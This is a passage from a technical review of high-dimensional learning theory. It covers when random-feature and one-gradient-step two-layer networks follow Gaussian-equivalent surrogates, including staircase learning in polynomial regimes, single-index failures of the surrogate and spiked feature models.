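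## Sample sizes that grow faster than the input dimension

Like clustered data and feature vectors of varying length, a large training set can break the Gaussian surrogate, even when the inputs are Gaussian and the hidden layer is random. In the proportional regime, a model with a random hidden layer can learn only the linear part of a target. If $n$ and $p$ grow like a higher power of $d$, the quadratic part becomes learnable, then the cubic part, and so on. Ridge regression still follows the surrogate in these regimes, but other losses follow it only for some targets.

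### Learning in steps

A Hermite expansion splits the target into parts of degree 1, 2, 3 and higher. With $d=1{,}000$ inputs there are 1,000 linear functions, 500,500 quadratic ones and about 167 million cubic ones. The number of functions of degree $k$ grows like $d^k$, and the kernel of a wide random layer gives each of them an eigenvalue of order $d^{-k}$. The functions the student cannot learn act as a ridge penalty and keep the effective penalty $\Lambda$ at order $1/n$ or above. The student learns a function only if its eigenvalue is well above $\Lambda$, so learning the degree-$k$ part takes about $d^k$ samples.

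*Generalization error of random features and kernel methods* (Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2021) proves a formula for the test error of random-feature ridge regression on inputs spread uniformly over a sphere or the corners of a cube. If the sample size $n$ lies well between $d^\ell$ and $d^{\ell+1}$, where $d$ is the input dimension, and the number of neurons $p$ exceeds $n$ by at least a small power of $d$, the test error against the noise-free target equals the variance of the part of the target above degree $\ell$. No kernel method does better, and adding neurons does not reduce the error. If $n$ instead exceeds $p$ by a small power of $d$, the same formula holds with $\ell$ determined by $p$.

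Their theorem also covers other inputs, under conditions that exclude some of the earlier failures. One condition, called hypercontractivity, bounds the higher moments of the leading eigenfunctions by powers of their variance. Features that are zero on almost every sample and huge on the rest violate it. Another condition requires the unlearned functions to contribute nearly the same amount to the squared length of most feature vectors, which excludes data whose samples differ greatly in scale.

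The theorem describes the flat parts of the curve between two steps. The earlier ridge formula gives the shape of a step. Take a very wide ReLU layer, a vanishing penalty and a purely quadratic target with variance 1, and let $N_2=d(d+1)/2$ be the number of quadratic functions:

| $n/N_2$ | Share of the target not learned | Test error from label noise of variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 1.08 |
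| 0.5 | 53% | 1.48 |
| 1 | 18% | 1.90 |
| 2 | 2% | 1.65 |
| 10 | 0.03% | 1.11 |

The last column has a small double descent peak near $n=N_2$. The peak stays finite because the functions of degree 4 and higher act as a penalty. Every step has such a peak if the labels are noisy, so a learning curve can go up and down several times.

In *Random features and polynomial rules*, Aguirre-López, Franz and Pastore (2024) trained a model with $p=10{,}000$ random ELU features on Gaussian inputs of dimension $d=30$, using the square loss and a tiny penalty. Each label was the sign of a polynomial with random coefficients, whose linear and quadratic terms each contributed half the variance. As the sample size $n$ grew, the classification error fell near $n=30$ and again near $n=450$, which is $d^2/2$, then rose to a peak near $n=p$. When they fixed $n=10{,}000$ and varied $p$ instead, the error also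 fell in stages, as $p$ passed the number of functions of each degree. Their theoretical curves, derived with the replica method, agreed well with the simulations over several orders of magnitude, although $d=30$ is far from the large-dimension limit.

### Ridge regression keeps following the surrogate

The noisy linear model can ignore the quadratic part of the covariance between neurons only while its eigenvalues, of order $\sqrt p/d$, shrink to zero. When $p$ is of order $d^2$, they no longer do, and the surrogate has to include the quadratic part:

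$$z=\kappa_0\mathbf 1+\kappa_1Wx+\frac{c_2}{\sqrt2}\,V_2\,g+\kappa_{>2}\,\xi .$$

Here $g$ consists of $N_2$ independent standard Gaussians that replace the normalised quadratic functions $(x_i^2-1)/\sqrt2$ and $x_ix_j$. The matrix $V_2$ contains each neuron's coefficients on those functions, so $V_2V_2^\top$ has the entries $\rho_{ij}^2$. Only the terms of degree 3 and higher remain as noise. For the ReLU, their variance is $\kappa_{>2}^2=(\pi-3)/(4\pi)\approx0.011$, about 3% of a neuron's variance, compared with 27% in the proportional regime. An odd activation such as tanh has $c_2=0$, so the quadratic step does not help it. Without a bias term, its features are odd functions of the input and cannot represent a quadratic function at any sample size.

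Hu, Lu and Misiakiewicz (2024), in *Asymptotics of Random Feature Regression Beyond the Linear Scaling Regime*, computed the limiting test error of ridge regression when $n$ and $p$ grow like any two powers of $d$, for inputs on a sphere. When $n$ is much smaller than $p$, the error equals that of kernel regression, the infinite-width limit. When $p$ is much smaller than $n$, it equals the same layer's error with unlimited data. If both grow at the same rate, the curve has a double descent peak at $n=p$, which earlier work had established only for the proportional regime. They also proved that Gaussian features with matching covariances give the same limiting error.

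Concentration of quadratic forms gives a reason to expect this. The earlier bound on the variance of $V_i$, the influence of a training sample on its own score, is proportional to $\|W\|^2\,\mathbb E\|\varphi\|^2/n^2$. If the penalty is fixed and positive, and $n$ and $p$ both grow like $d^k$, then $\|W\|^2$ grows like $d^{k-1}$ and $\mathbb E\|\varphi\|^2$ like $d^k$. The bound is then of order $1/d$ for every $k\ge1$, so quadratic forms still concentrate.

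### Inputs with a power-law spectrum

All these results assume that the inputs vary equally in every direction, but the variances of images' principal components fall roughly like a power law. Rizzi, Wortsman Zurich and Loureiro (2026), in *Learning between the peaks*, studied kernel ridge regression on Gaussian inputs whose variance in the $j$-th direction is proportional to $j^{-\alpha}$, with the variances scaled to sum to 1. The sum $r=\sum_{j\le d}j^{-\alpha}$ acts as an effective dimension. It grows like $d^{1-\alpha}$ for $\alpha<1$ and stays bounded for $\alpha>1$.

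For kernels that are polynomials of the inner product of two inputs, they proved that Karkada and colleagues' rule for computing kernel eigenvalues from pixel variances becomes exact in the limit. The proof requires the participation ratio (Karkada and colleagues' effective dimension, which differs from $r$) to go to infinity, which it does for $\alpha\le1$.

The staircase changes because functions of the same degree now have very different eigenvalues. A degree-$m$ function of the leading directions has an eigenvalue of order $r^{-m}$, so the student can learn it from about $d^{m(1-\alpha)}$ samples instead of $d^m$. If $d=10{,}000$ and $\alpha=1/2$, then $r$ is about 200, and the student needs on the order of $r^2=40{,}000$ samples to learn a quadratic function of the leading directions. It would need about 50 million if the variances were equal. A quadratic function of the last directions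 still needs on the order of $d^2$ samples.

Rizzi and colleagues found that, although the steps move, the part of the error due to noise still peaks when $n$ is of order $d$, $d^2$ and so on, but the peaks flatten as $\alpha$ grows. For $\alpha>1$, this part of the error stops depending on the sample size and settles at a constant if there is no penalty. With a fixed penalty, it vanishes at a known rate.

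These results suggest that image datasets are well past the linear step even when $n$ is of the same order as the number of pixels. Karkada and colleagues measured a participation ratio of about 9 for CIFAR-5m, and 9 variables have only 45 quadratic monomials. The behaviour of the Gaussian surrogate beyond the proportional regime therefore matters in practice.

### Regression on all quadratic functions

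In December 2025, Wen and colleagues showed that the agreement found for ridge regression does not carry over to other losses. Their simplest example drops the random layer and uses all $N_2$ quadratic functions, $(x_i^2-1)/\sqrt2$ and $x_ix_j$, as features. For standard Gaussian inputs these features are uncorrelated and have variance 1, so the surrogate is a vector of independent standard Gaussians.

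The weights of a readout on these features fit into a symmetric $d\times d$ matrix $B$, and the score is

$$a=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\big(x^\top Bx-\mathrm{tr}\,B\big)=\sum_{i=1}^d b_i\,\frac{(u_i\cdot x)^2-1}{\sqrt2},$$

where $b_i$ and $u_i$ are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of $B$. The score is a sum of $d$ independent terms. If the weight vector has length 1, then $\sum_ib_i^2=1$ and the fourth moment of the score is $3+12\sum_ib_i^4$. It is close to 3, the value for a standard Gaussian, when no eigenvalue dominates. By the Nualart–Peccati theorem, this condition is also sufficient: a normalised Hermite polynomial of fixed degree in many Gaussian variables becomes Gaussian exactly when its fourth moment goes to 3.

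A target with random coefficients has eigenvalues of at most about $2/\sqrt d$, so its values are nearly Gaussian. The single-index target $(t^2-1)/\sqrt2$, where $t=u\cdot x$ is the projection on one direction, has one eigenvalue equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. This target has a fourth moment of 15 for every $d$. It is positive only when $|t|>1$, which happens 31.7% of the time, compared with 50% for a Gaussian with mean zero.

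Ridge regression recovers a multiple $\alpha$ of the target's weights plus a remainder. Wen and colleagues state that the matrix of the remainder has only small eigenvalues, so the remainder adds Gaussian noise to the score. The two targets therefore lead to different scores:

$$a\approx\alpha\,G_1+\tau\,G_2\quad\text{(random coefficients)},\qquad a\approx\alpha\,\frac{G_1^2-1}{\sqrt2}+\tau\,G_2\quad\text{(single index)}.$$

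Here $G_1$ and $G_2$ are independent standard Gaussians and $\tau$ is the length of the remainder. In the first case $G_1$ is the target, so the target and the score are jointly Gaussian. In the second case $G_1$ is the projection $t$, and the score keeps a chi-squared part no matter how large $d$ becomes.

The means and covariances are the same in both cases, so the squared error is too. With $n=N_2/2$ noiseless samples and a vanishing penalty, the ridge formula gives $\alpha=\tau=0.5$ and a squared error of half the target's variance for both targets. When the sign of the score is used to predict the sign of the target, the surrogate's error rate is $\arccos(1/\sqrt2)/\pi=25\%$, which is correct for the random coefficients. For the single-index target, the formula for the score gives about 29%, hardly better than the 31.7% error from always predicting a negative sign. In the surrogate,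 the same student looks far better than guessing, which is wrong 50% of the time.

Under Saeed and Montanari's condition, no domain of Gaussianity contains the weights of the single-index target, because their score is not Gaussian. The cause is similar to that in Mai and Liao's informative factors, where the central limit theorem also does not apply to a single direction with a large weight. Here, however, the inputs are Gaussian and have no clusters, and the non-Gaussian direction comes from the nonlinear features and the target.

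### Two targets and four combinations of losses

Wen and colleagues tested ReLU random features with $d=50$, $n=1{,}250$ ($n/d^2=0.5$) and a penalty of 0.001. Both targets had mean 1, a quadratic part with variance 4 and a cubic part with variance 1. One depended on a single projection of the input, and the other had random coefficients spread over all quadratic and cubic functions. They trained with the square loss or the hinge loss and measured the squared error or the share of wrong signs (the 0–1 loss). The Gaussian surrogate that treats the whole response as signal predicts the same test error for both targets.

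| Training loss | Test loss | Random coefficients | Single-index target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Squared error | Surrogate correct | Surrogate correct |
| Square | Wrong signs | Surrogate correct | Surrogate wrong |
| Hinge | Squared error | Surrogate correct | Surrogate wrong |
| Hinge | Wrong signs | Surrogate correct | Surrogate wrong |

A match for one target therefore does not guarantee a match for another, even with identical features, losses and sample sizes. In the second row only the way of counting errors changes, while in the third row the trained weights differ from the surrogate's.

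They also plotted the scores on fresh inputs for squared activations, $\sigma(t)=t^2$, with $n=2{,}500$ and $p=1{,}250$. They had trained with the square loss in both cases, but the histogram was approximately Gaussian for random coefficients and clearly not Gaussian for the single-index target.

Most theories of classification use single-index labels, such as the sign of $\theta_0\cdot x$ or a logistic function of it. According to Wen and colleagues, the surrogate generally needs a correction in the quadratic regime when the label depends on a linear projection of the input and either loss is not quadratic. The dependence can be partial, as when the label is a linear function of $x$ multiplied by a high-degree polynomial.

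The experiment of Aguirre-López and colleagues seems to contradict this. Their labels contain a linear part, and they measured error by counting wrong signs. Their predicted curves assumed that the signal and the score are jointly Gaussian, yet the curves matched the simulations. The agreement comes from a symmetry in the label, which is the sign of a sum of two nearly Gaussian variables, the linear part $t$ and the quadratic part. Reversing the signs of both variables reverses the label but leaves $t^2-1$ unchanged, so the label is uncorrelated with $t^2-1$. The square loss therefore gives $t^2-1$ no special weight, and the score has no chi-squared part.

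### Conditioning on the target direction

To correct the surrogate, Wen and colleagues keep the true distribution along the few directions that the label depends on and use Gaussians for everything else. For a label that depends on $t=u\cdot x$, their conditional Gaussian model is

$$z=\kappa_0\mathbf 1+\kappa_1\,r_1\,t+\frac{c_2}{2}\,r_2\,(t^2-1)+z_\perp,\qquad r_1=(w_j\cdot u)_{j\le p},\quad r_2=\big((w_j\cdot u)^2\big)_{j\le p}.$$

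The Gaussian vector $z_\perp$ is independent of $t$ and has the covariance of the features after removing the $t$ and $t^2-1$ terms. The label is the true function of $t$. In this model, the coefficient of $r_2$ is a function of $t$, whereas the ordinary surrogate would treat the two as independent Gaussians. If the label depends on $s$ directions, the model has $s(s+1)/2$ non-Gaussian components, which is 1 for a single-index target and 6 for three directions. If the label has no linear component, the correction disappears and the model reduces to the ordinary surrogate.

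The proportional regime doesn't need this correction because $r_2$ is small there. Its squared length is about $3p/d^2$, since the fourth power of $w_j\cdot u$ averages about $3/d^2$. With $p=d=10{,}000$ that is 0.0003, so $t^2-1$ is lost in the feature noise. With $p=d^2/2$ it is 1.5, however large $d$ is. The same sizes apply to the square of any other projection, but the readout spreads its weight thinly over those squares, so their sum is Gaussian. The readout puts a large weight on $t^2-1$ because the labels depend on it.

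The products of $t$ with the other input directions also depend on $t$, but the model treats them as Gaussian. They make up only $d-1$ of the about $d^2/2$ quadratic functions, and the proof shows that their dependence on $t$ has a vanishing effect.

### What the theorem assumes

The main theorem states that the training error of the random features model has the same limit as that of the conditional Gaussian model when $n$ and $p$ are both of order $d^2$. A second theorem extends this to the test error. The setting is narrower than in the simulations:

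- The inputs are standard Gaussian, and the first-layer weight vectors are uniform on the unit sphere and independent of the data.
- The activation is a polynomial with a nonzero mean and a nonzero quadratic coefficient. Its linear coefficient has to shrink as $d$ grows, but more slowly than $1/\sqrt d$. This excludes the ReLU.
- The training loss is convex with three bounded derivatives. The logistic loss qualifies and the hinge loss does not. The square loss needs only minor changes to the proof.
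- The penalty may shrink slowly with $d$ but can't be exactly zero.
- The label depends on a fixed number of linear projections and of higher-degree polynomials whose values are themselves nearly Gaussian. In classification, the labels must also contain some noise.

For the test error, the theorem also requires a smooth test loss, enough curvature in the training loss, and convergence of a slightly modified training problem in the conditional model. Even the logistic loss needs a small modification to satisfy the curvature condition. The share of wrong signs is not a smooth loss, so the evidence for three of the four combinations in the experiment is numerical. Wen and colleagues describe the condition on the linear coefficient as technical. They need it in the last step of the proof to control the $d$ large eigenvalues that the linear part of the activation produces in the feature covariance.

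Like Hu and Lu, they replace one sample at a time, but in two rounds. The first round replaces the terms of degree 3 and higher with Gaussian noise. The second does the same for the quadratic functions outside the target direction. For the second round, they have to show that training does not align with some other direction $v$, which would create a chi-squared part unrelated to the target. To show this, they remove $v$ from all inputs and all first-layer weights, solve the training problem again and compare the two solutions. The argument has to hold for every $v$ at once.

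### Decision boundaries and separable data

Wen and colleagues trained random features with $d=30$ and $n=2{,}250$ on labels whose true boundary a quadratic classifier can draw but a linear one cannot. Labels were positive when the projection $t=(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$ was above 1 or below $-1$, so the boundary is two parallel hyperplanes. For each pair of values of $x_1$ and $x_2$, they measured how often the student predicted a positive label when the other inputs were random. Along the line $x_1=x_2$, these probabilities agreed with those of the conditional model. The ordinary surrogate cannot describe such a boundary, because it samples its quadratic features independently of the position $x$.

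Another experiment tested when some readout classifies all the training data correctly. It used $d=50$ and $n=1{,}125$, with 60 trials per setting and labels from a logistic model whose signal was a cubic polynomial of one projection. It varied the strength of the signal and, separately, its constant term. If the labels are purely random, a perfect readout exists as soon as $p/n$ exceeds 0.5, which is Cover's threshold. When the labels depended on the signal, the measured threshold closely followed the curve of the conditional model and differed from that of the Gaussian surrogate.

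The conditional model also reproduced double descent in logistic regression with a penalty of 0.0001 at $d=40$. With 1,200 samples, the training loss fell steadily as the layer grew wider, while the test loss peaked and then fell again.

These predictions come from a small system of equations, as in the Gaussian case. Given the values of $t$ on the training samples, the remaining features are Gaussian and the comparison inequalities apply. The number of unknowns grows like $s^2$, where $s$ is the number of directions in the label. Wen and colleagues left the formulas to a companion paper on kernel and random features models. They announced another paper for sample sizes of order $d^3$ and above, where the model must also condition on quadratic and higher-degree components of the label. Neither paper appears to have come out by early December 2026.

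## Features shaped by gradient descent

Almost all the exact results so far assume random hidden weights. Gradient descent makes the weights depend on the labels. A single step can break the Gaussian equivalence, even in the proportional regime with Gaussian inputs, where the equivalence holds for random weights.

The standard setting is a network with one hidden layer, whose score is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt p}\sum_{j=1}^p u_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x).$$

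Initially, the $w_j$ are random vectors of length about 1 and the $u_j$ are random numbers of size about $1/\sqrt p$. Theorists hold the $u_j$ fixed and take one gradient step on the $w_j$ with the square loss. They then discard the $u_j$ and fit a new readout by ridge regression on $n$ fresh samples. Because these samples are independent of the updated weights, the regression can again be analyzed with the feature map held fixed.

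### One step adds one direction

The gradient for neuron $j$ is an average of $y_i\,u_j\,\sigma'(w_j\cdot x_i)\,x_i$ over the training samples. (The network's own initial output is tiny and drops out.) The derivative $\sigma'$ has the average value $\kappa_1$, the slope of the best linear fit to the activation. Putting in this average gives the update

$$w_j\;\to\;w_j+\eta\,\kappa_1u_j\,h,\qquad h=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,x_i,$$

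where $\eta$ is the step size. Every neuron moves along the same vector $h$, and only the distance differs, so the step adds a matrix of rank one to the weights. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, proved that the rest of the gradient is smaller by a factor of about $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithms, when measured by its largest singular value.

The vector $h$ is a crude estimate of $\beta_1$, the coefficients of the linear part of the target. In the proportional regime its noise does not average out. Its squared length is about $\|\beta_1\|^2+\frac dn\,\mathbb E[y^2]$, so the cosine $\gamma$ of its angle with $\beta_1$ satisfies

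$$\gamma^2=\frac{\|\beta_1\|^2}{\|\beta_1\|^2+\frac dn\,\mathbb E[y^2]}.$$

For a noiseless target $\tanh(\theta_0\cdot x)$ with $\|\theta_0\|=1$, this gives $\gamma\approx0.69$ at $n=d$ and $0.89$ at $n=4d$. If the target has no linear part, $h$ is pure noise and the network learns nothing about the target from the step.

### Small steps stay linear

The step moves each neuron by a distance of order $\eta/\sqrt p$, which is tiny when $\eta$ is of order 1. But all the neurons move along the same line, so the step can still add a large singular value, called a spike, separate from those of the random weights. By Ba and colleagues' formula, the spike appears once $\eta\kappa_1\|h\|$ exceeds $(p/d)^{1/4}$. For tanh neurons, the tanh target above, $n=4d$ and $p=2d$, this happens when $\eta$ exceeds about 2.9.

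Ba and colleagues proved that the Gaussian equivalence still holds after any fixed number of gradient steps of this size. Ridge regression on the trained features has the same test error as ridge regression on the noisy linear features $\kappa_1Wx+\kappa_\star\xi$, where $W$ contains the updated weights. The proof requires an odd, smooth activation and a single-index target.

The equivalence still holds after the gradient step because the neurons' weight vectors remain nearly perpendicular. The step changes the overlap between neurons $i$ and $j$ mainly by $\eta^2\kappa_1^2u_iu_j\|h\|^2$, which is of order $\eta^2/p$. For $\eta=1$ and $p=d=10{,}000$, that is about 0.0001, while the overlaps of random weights are about 0.01. With $\eta$ of order $\sqrt p$, the change is of order 1, and this argument no longer works.

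Since the surrogate is still linear in $x$, the network cannot beat the best linear predictor. But Ba and colleagues showed that one small gradient step lowers the limiting test error below that of the untrained layer at every ratio of $n$, $p$ and $d$, unless the activation or the target has no linear part. The gain shrinks to zero as the layer becomes wider, because a wide random layer already learns the linear part well. Their formulas agreed with simulations at $d=512$, including a ReLU network that took 50 steps with $\eta=0.2$ on a tanh target.

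The theorem assumes that the number of steps stays fixed as $n$ grows, and Ba and colleagues saw its predictions fail when they trained the first layer for longer. Student and target both used the ReLU, with $d=512$, $p=2d$ and $\eta=0.1$. After about 30 steps, the surrogate began to overestimate the test error, and at about the same time the network started to fit the nonlinear part of the target. As a possible explanation, they suggest that the weights have to travel far from their starting point before the training loss becomes small, and that the features can then represent nonlinear functions that the surrogate cannot. The timing supports this.

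### A large step beats every linear predictor

With $\eta$ of order $\sqrt p$, a neuron's weights become $w_j+r_jv$, where $v$ is the unit vector along $h$ and the shift $r_j=\eta\kappa_1u_j\|h\|$ is of order 1. Write $t=v\cdot x$ for the projection of the input on the learned direction. If we average the outputs of many neurons with nearly the same shift $r$, the random parts cancel and leave

$$\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\sigma(w_j\cdot x+rt)\;\approx\;\mathbb E\big[\sigma(g+rt)\big],$$

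with $g$ a standard Gaussian and $m$ the number of neurons in the average. This is a nonlinear function of $t$. For the error function it equals $\mathrm{erf}(rt/\sqrt3)$, so neurons with $r=\sqrt3$ reproduce the target $\mathrm{erf}(t)$ exactly.

Ba and colleagues used this construction to bound the test error of ridge regression from above by ten times the squared error of the best such average, plus terms that vanish as $n/d$ grows. If student and target both use the error function, the test error is at most of order $d/n$, whereas no kernel method in a broad class can have an error below the variance of the target's nonlinear part. The network's error also falls below that limit when both use tanh and $n/d$ is large enough. For the softplus, a smoothed ReLU, the best average leaves an error of about 0.03, and the simulated test error did not go to zero.

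The bound doesn't give a learning curve, and it says nothing about steps between the two sizes.

### The step size sets the polynomial degree

Moniri, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step*, filled the gap between 1 and $\sqrt n$ by considering steps of size $\eta=n^\alpha$ with $0<\alpha<\frac12$. A Taylor expansion of the activation around the untrained input, with each derivative replaced by its average, gives

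$$\sigma(w_j\cdot x+\eta\kappa_1u_j\,h\cdot x)\;\approx\;\sigma(w_j\cdot x)+\sum_{k\ge1}\frac{c_k}{k!}\,(\eta\kappa_1u_j)^k\,(h\cdot x)^k .$$

The $k$-th term is the same function $(h\cdot x)^k$ in every neuron, multiplied by a number that depends on the neuron, so over a training set it is a matrix of rank one. Its size is about $\eta^k\cdot\sqrt n\cdot p^{(1-k)/2}$, where the factor $\sqrt n$ comes from the samples and the last factor from the $p$ numbers $u_j^k$. The matrix of untrained features has size $\sqrt n$, so the $k$-th term stands out from them only if $\eta^k$ exceeds $p^{(k-1)/2}$, which means $\alpha>\frac{k-1}{2k}$.

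| Step size | For $n=10{,}000$ | Spikes in the features | Highest power of $h\cdot x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1$ to $n^{1/4}$ | 1 to 10 | 1 | linear |
| $n^{1/4}$ to $n^{1/3}$ | 10 to 22 | 2 | quadratic |
| $n^{1/3}$ to $n^{3/8}$ | 22 to 32 | 3 | cubic |
| approaching $n^{1/2}$ | approaching 100 | grows without limit | grows without limit |

The weight matrix has a single spike in all of these rows. The extra spikes appear in the features because the activation produces powers of that one projection.

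The ordinary surrogate fails here, so Moniri and colleagues split the features into an untrained part and spikes, and applied the usual Gaussian equivalence only to the untrained part. They proved that replacing the trained features with the untrained ones plus the spikes in the table does not change the training and test errors of ridge regression in the limit. With one spike, the step lowers the test error by $\Gamma_1\gamma^2\|\beta_1\|^2$. With two spikes, the error falls by a further $\tfrac12\Gamma_2\gamma^4F_2^2$, where $F_2^2$ is the variance of the target's quadratic part. Neither $\Gamma_1$ nor $\Gamma_2$ depends on the target.

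The factor $\gamma^4$ means that the network can use a quadratic component only along a direction it has already found from the linear component. The gradient step therefore does not help with a target that has no linear part, even if its quadratic part is strong.

The limiting error is constant within each row of the table and drops from one row to the next as the step size grows. Moniri and colleagues compared two targets with $n=1{,}000$, $p=500$, $d=300$ and a shifted ReLU. One was linear with label noise of variance 1, and the other replaced the noise with a quadratic term of the same variance. For $\alpha$ below $1/4$, the errors fell as the network learned the linear part. Above $1/4$, the two curves separated because only the second target had a quadratic part to learn. The transitions are smooth at this size, and the proofs suggest slow convergence to the limit.

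### Fixing the projection

As $\eta$ reaches order $\sqrt p$ the number of spikes diverges, so adding them one by one no longer works. The solution is to treat the projection $t$ as known. For a fixed value of $t$, a neuron with shift $r$ computes $\sigma(w_j\cdot x+rt)$. This is an ordinary random neuron with the activation $\sigma(\,\cdot+rt)$, so the three-constant recipe for random layers applies, with constants that now depend on $t$:

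$$z=\kappa_0(t)\,\mathbf 1+\kappa_1(t)\,Wx+\kappa_\star(t)\,\xi,$$

$$\kappa_0(t)=\mathbb E[\sigma(g+rt)],\quad \kappa_1(t)=\mathbb E[g\,\sigma(g+rt)],\quad \kappa_\star(t)^2=\mathbb E[\sigma(g+rt)^2]-\kappa_0(t)^2-\kappa_1(t)^2 .$$

Here $W$ is the random part of the weights, and all neurons have the same shift, which holds if all the initial $u_j$ are equal. *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time* (Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues, 2023) proves a conditional Gaussian equivalence of this kind. *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step* (Cui, Pesce and colleagues, 2024) gives the explicit map above and calculates learning curves from it.

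The surrogate is a mixture of Gaussians, like the one-Gaussian-per-class model for clustered data, but with a separate Gaussian for every value of $t$. The learning-curve calculation then runs as before, with one extra average over $t$ at the end. If the first step used so much data that $v$ coincides with the target direction, the test error for a noiseless target $f(t)$ is

$$E_{\rm test}=\mathbb E_t\Big[\big(f(t)-m_0\,\kappa_0(t)-m_1\,t\,\kappa_1(t)\big)^2+\kappa_1(t)^2q_1+\kappa_\star(t)^2q_2\Big].$$

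The readout determines four numbers. Two, $m_0$ and $m_1$, specify the function of $t$ that it has learned. The other two, $q_1$ and $q_2$, are the variances contributed by the remaining input directions and by the feature noise. They solve a small system of equations in which the effect of a training sample on its own score also depends on $t$, as $V(t)=\kappa_1(t)^2V_1+\kappa_\star(t)^2V_2$.

Because of this dependence on $t$, a single Gaussian with the right total covariance would not be exact even for ridge regression. With the error function and $r=\sqrt3$, a neuron's variance around its mean is 0.46 at $t=0$ and only 0.10 at $t=1$. Quadratic forms therefore differ from sample to sample, as they do when feature vectors vary in length.

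The formula also bounds the test error after one step. Cui and colleagues showed that, with a very large first batch and a tuned penalty, this error is at most that of the best multiple of $\kappa_0(t)$ and at least that of the best combination of $\kappa_0(t)$ and $t\kappa_1(t)$. For error-function neurons with $r=\sqrt3$ and the target $\sin t$, both bounds are about 1.9% of the target's variance, compared with 14.9% for the best linear predictor. Tuning the step size changes $r$, which changes both functions. If the initial $u_j$ take several values, each value contributes its own pair of functions, so the network can fit more targets.

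### How well the curves match

Cui and colleagues compared their predictions with simulations of two-layer networks after one gradient step, at $d=2{,}000$. The networks used tanh activations, the targets were tanh and sine functions of one projection of the input, and each point averaged five runs. The predicted curves closely followed the simulated test errors for several sizes of the first batch. Networks with trained first layers had lower test error than the best linear predictor, while the error with an untrained first layer stayed well above that of the linear predictor.

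This evidence is stronger than it may look, because the formula relies on an approximation that is absent from the simulated networks. At this step size, the neglected part of the gradient is no longer small compared with the initial weights. Cui and colleagues ignore any structure in it and model it as additional random weights, which increase the variance of the random part of the weights. They also derived the equations with the non-rigorous replica method. For the same maximal step size, *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Spectrum of Learned Features* (2024) later proved an equivalence to random features with a spike, along with an exact formula for the test error. The proof holds in the limit of large first batches and allows an initial readout with finitely many distinct values.

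In the directions perpendicular to $v$, the features are still those of a random layer, so the student remains linear there. Dandi and colleagues illustrate this with two targets at $d=256$. For $x_1+x_1x_2$, one step learns the direction of $x_1$. Once $x_1$ is fixed, $x_1x_2$ is a linear function of $x_2$, and the readout can fit it through the term $\kappa_1(t)Wx$ if the slope $\kappa_1(t)$ varies in the right way with $t$. For the ReLU, the slope increases with $t$. The test error fell far below that of random features. For $x_1+x_2x_3$, the step again learns the direction of $x_1$, but $x_2x_3$ does not involve $x_1$, and training did not improve generalisation.

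### Several directions

With a batch of order $d$ samples, the network can learn only one direction in one gradient step, whatever the target. Dandi and colleagues proved that learning several directions in one step takes at least order $d^2$ samples, and that some targets require order $d^3$ or more. The network can learn several directions from fewer samples by taking more steps.

The second gradient sees neurons that the first step has already shifted. Expanding $\sigma'$ around the untrained input, as before, gives a sum of rank-one terms with the directions

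$$h_k=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,(h\cdot x_i)^k\,x_i,\qquad k=0,1,2,\dots$$

For $k=0$, this is the earlier linear estimate. For $k=1$, it weights each sample by its projection on the direction already learned. With the target $x_1+x_1x_2$, the average of $y\,x_1x_2$ is 1, so $h_1$ points partly along the second coordinate and the network learns that coordinate.

Dandi and colleagues proved that, with a fixed number of neurons and fresh batches of order $d$, each step can add the directions in which the target is linear once the projections already learned are fixed. For $x_1+x_2+x_1^2-x_2^2$, the first step learns $x_1+x_2$. The quadratic part equals $(x_1+x_2)(x_1-x_2)$, so the second step learns $x_1-x_2$. If $x_2^2$ is added instead of subtracted, the second direction appears only as a square, and no fixed number of steps finds it.

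*Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (Moniri and Hassani, May 2026) analyzes two gradient steps in networks whose width is proportional to $d$. With step sizes $p^{\alpha_1}$ and $p^{\alpha_2}$, the term with $h_k$ has size $p^{\alpha_2-k(1/2-\alpha_1)}$. The second step therefore adds $\lfloor \alpha_2/(\frac12-\alpha_1) \rfloor$ new directions, up to a limit set by the degree of the activation. If $\alpha_1+\alpha_2<\frac12$, it adds none, and two steps on the same data have exactly the same effect as one step whose size is their sum.

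Moniri and Hassani also found that the weights can align with a direction along which the target has no linear part only if the second step reuses the first step's samples. Reuse makes this possible because the projection $h\cdot x_i$ then contains the sample's own label, multiplied by about $d/n$. For example, the target $y=t^3-3t$, with $t$ the projection on the target direction, has no linear part, but its cube does, since the average of $y^3t$ is 324. The cube enters through $h_2$. Their simulation used $n=40{,}000$, $d=14{,}000$, $p=20{,}000$, $\alpha_1=0.3$ and $\alpha_2=0.4$, for which the rule allows $h_1$ and $h_2$. The second singular vector of the weights aligned with the target when they reused the batch and did not when they drew a new one.

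These results describe the spikes in the weights. Moniri and Hassani do not derive the learning curve of a readout on such features. Deriving it would require fixing several projections at once.

### A spike in the inputs instead of the weights

The first-layer weights and the input enter a neuron only through their product, so stretching the weights along a direction has the same effect as stretching the input along it. In *How does feature learning reshape the function space?*, Lobo, Loureiro and colleagues (2026) showed that after one gradient step of less than maximal size, the kernel of the trained layer is close to the kernel of the untrained layer applied to inputs stretched along the target direction.

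Real inputs are often already stretched along a few directions. In images, for example, a few principal components carry most of the variance. If such a component predicts the label, even a random layer is no longer equivalent to a noisy linear model. Demir and Doğan (2024), in *Input-Label Correlation Governs a Linear-to-Nonlinear Transition…*, studied Gaussian inputs with variance $1+\delta$ along one direction and 1 along all others. The label is a nonlinear function of the input's projection onto a second direction, and $\gamma$ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions.

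In ridge regression on random features at $d=400$ and $n=500$ with $\delta=\sqrt d=20$, the noisy linear model predicted the test error for every activation tested when $\gamma$ was of order $1/\sqrt d$. When $\gamma=1$ it failed, but a noisy polynomial model, which keeps higher Hermite terms of the activation, predicted the error accurately. Experiments on CIFAR-10 showed the same transition. Large variance alone therefore doesn't make the noisy linear model inaccurate if the labels don't depend on the high-variance direction.

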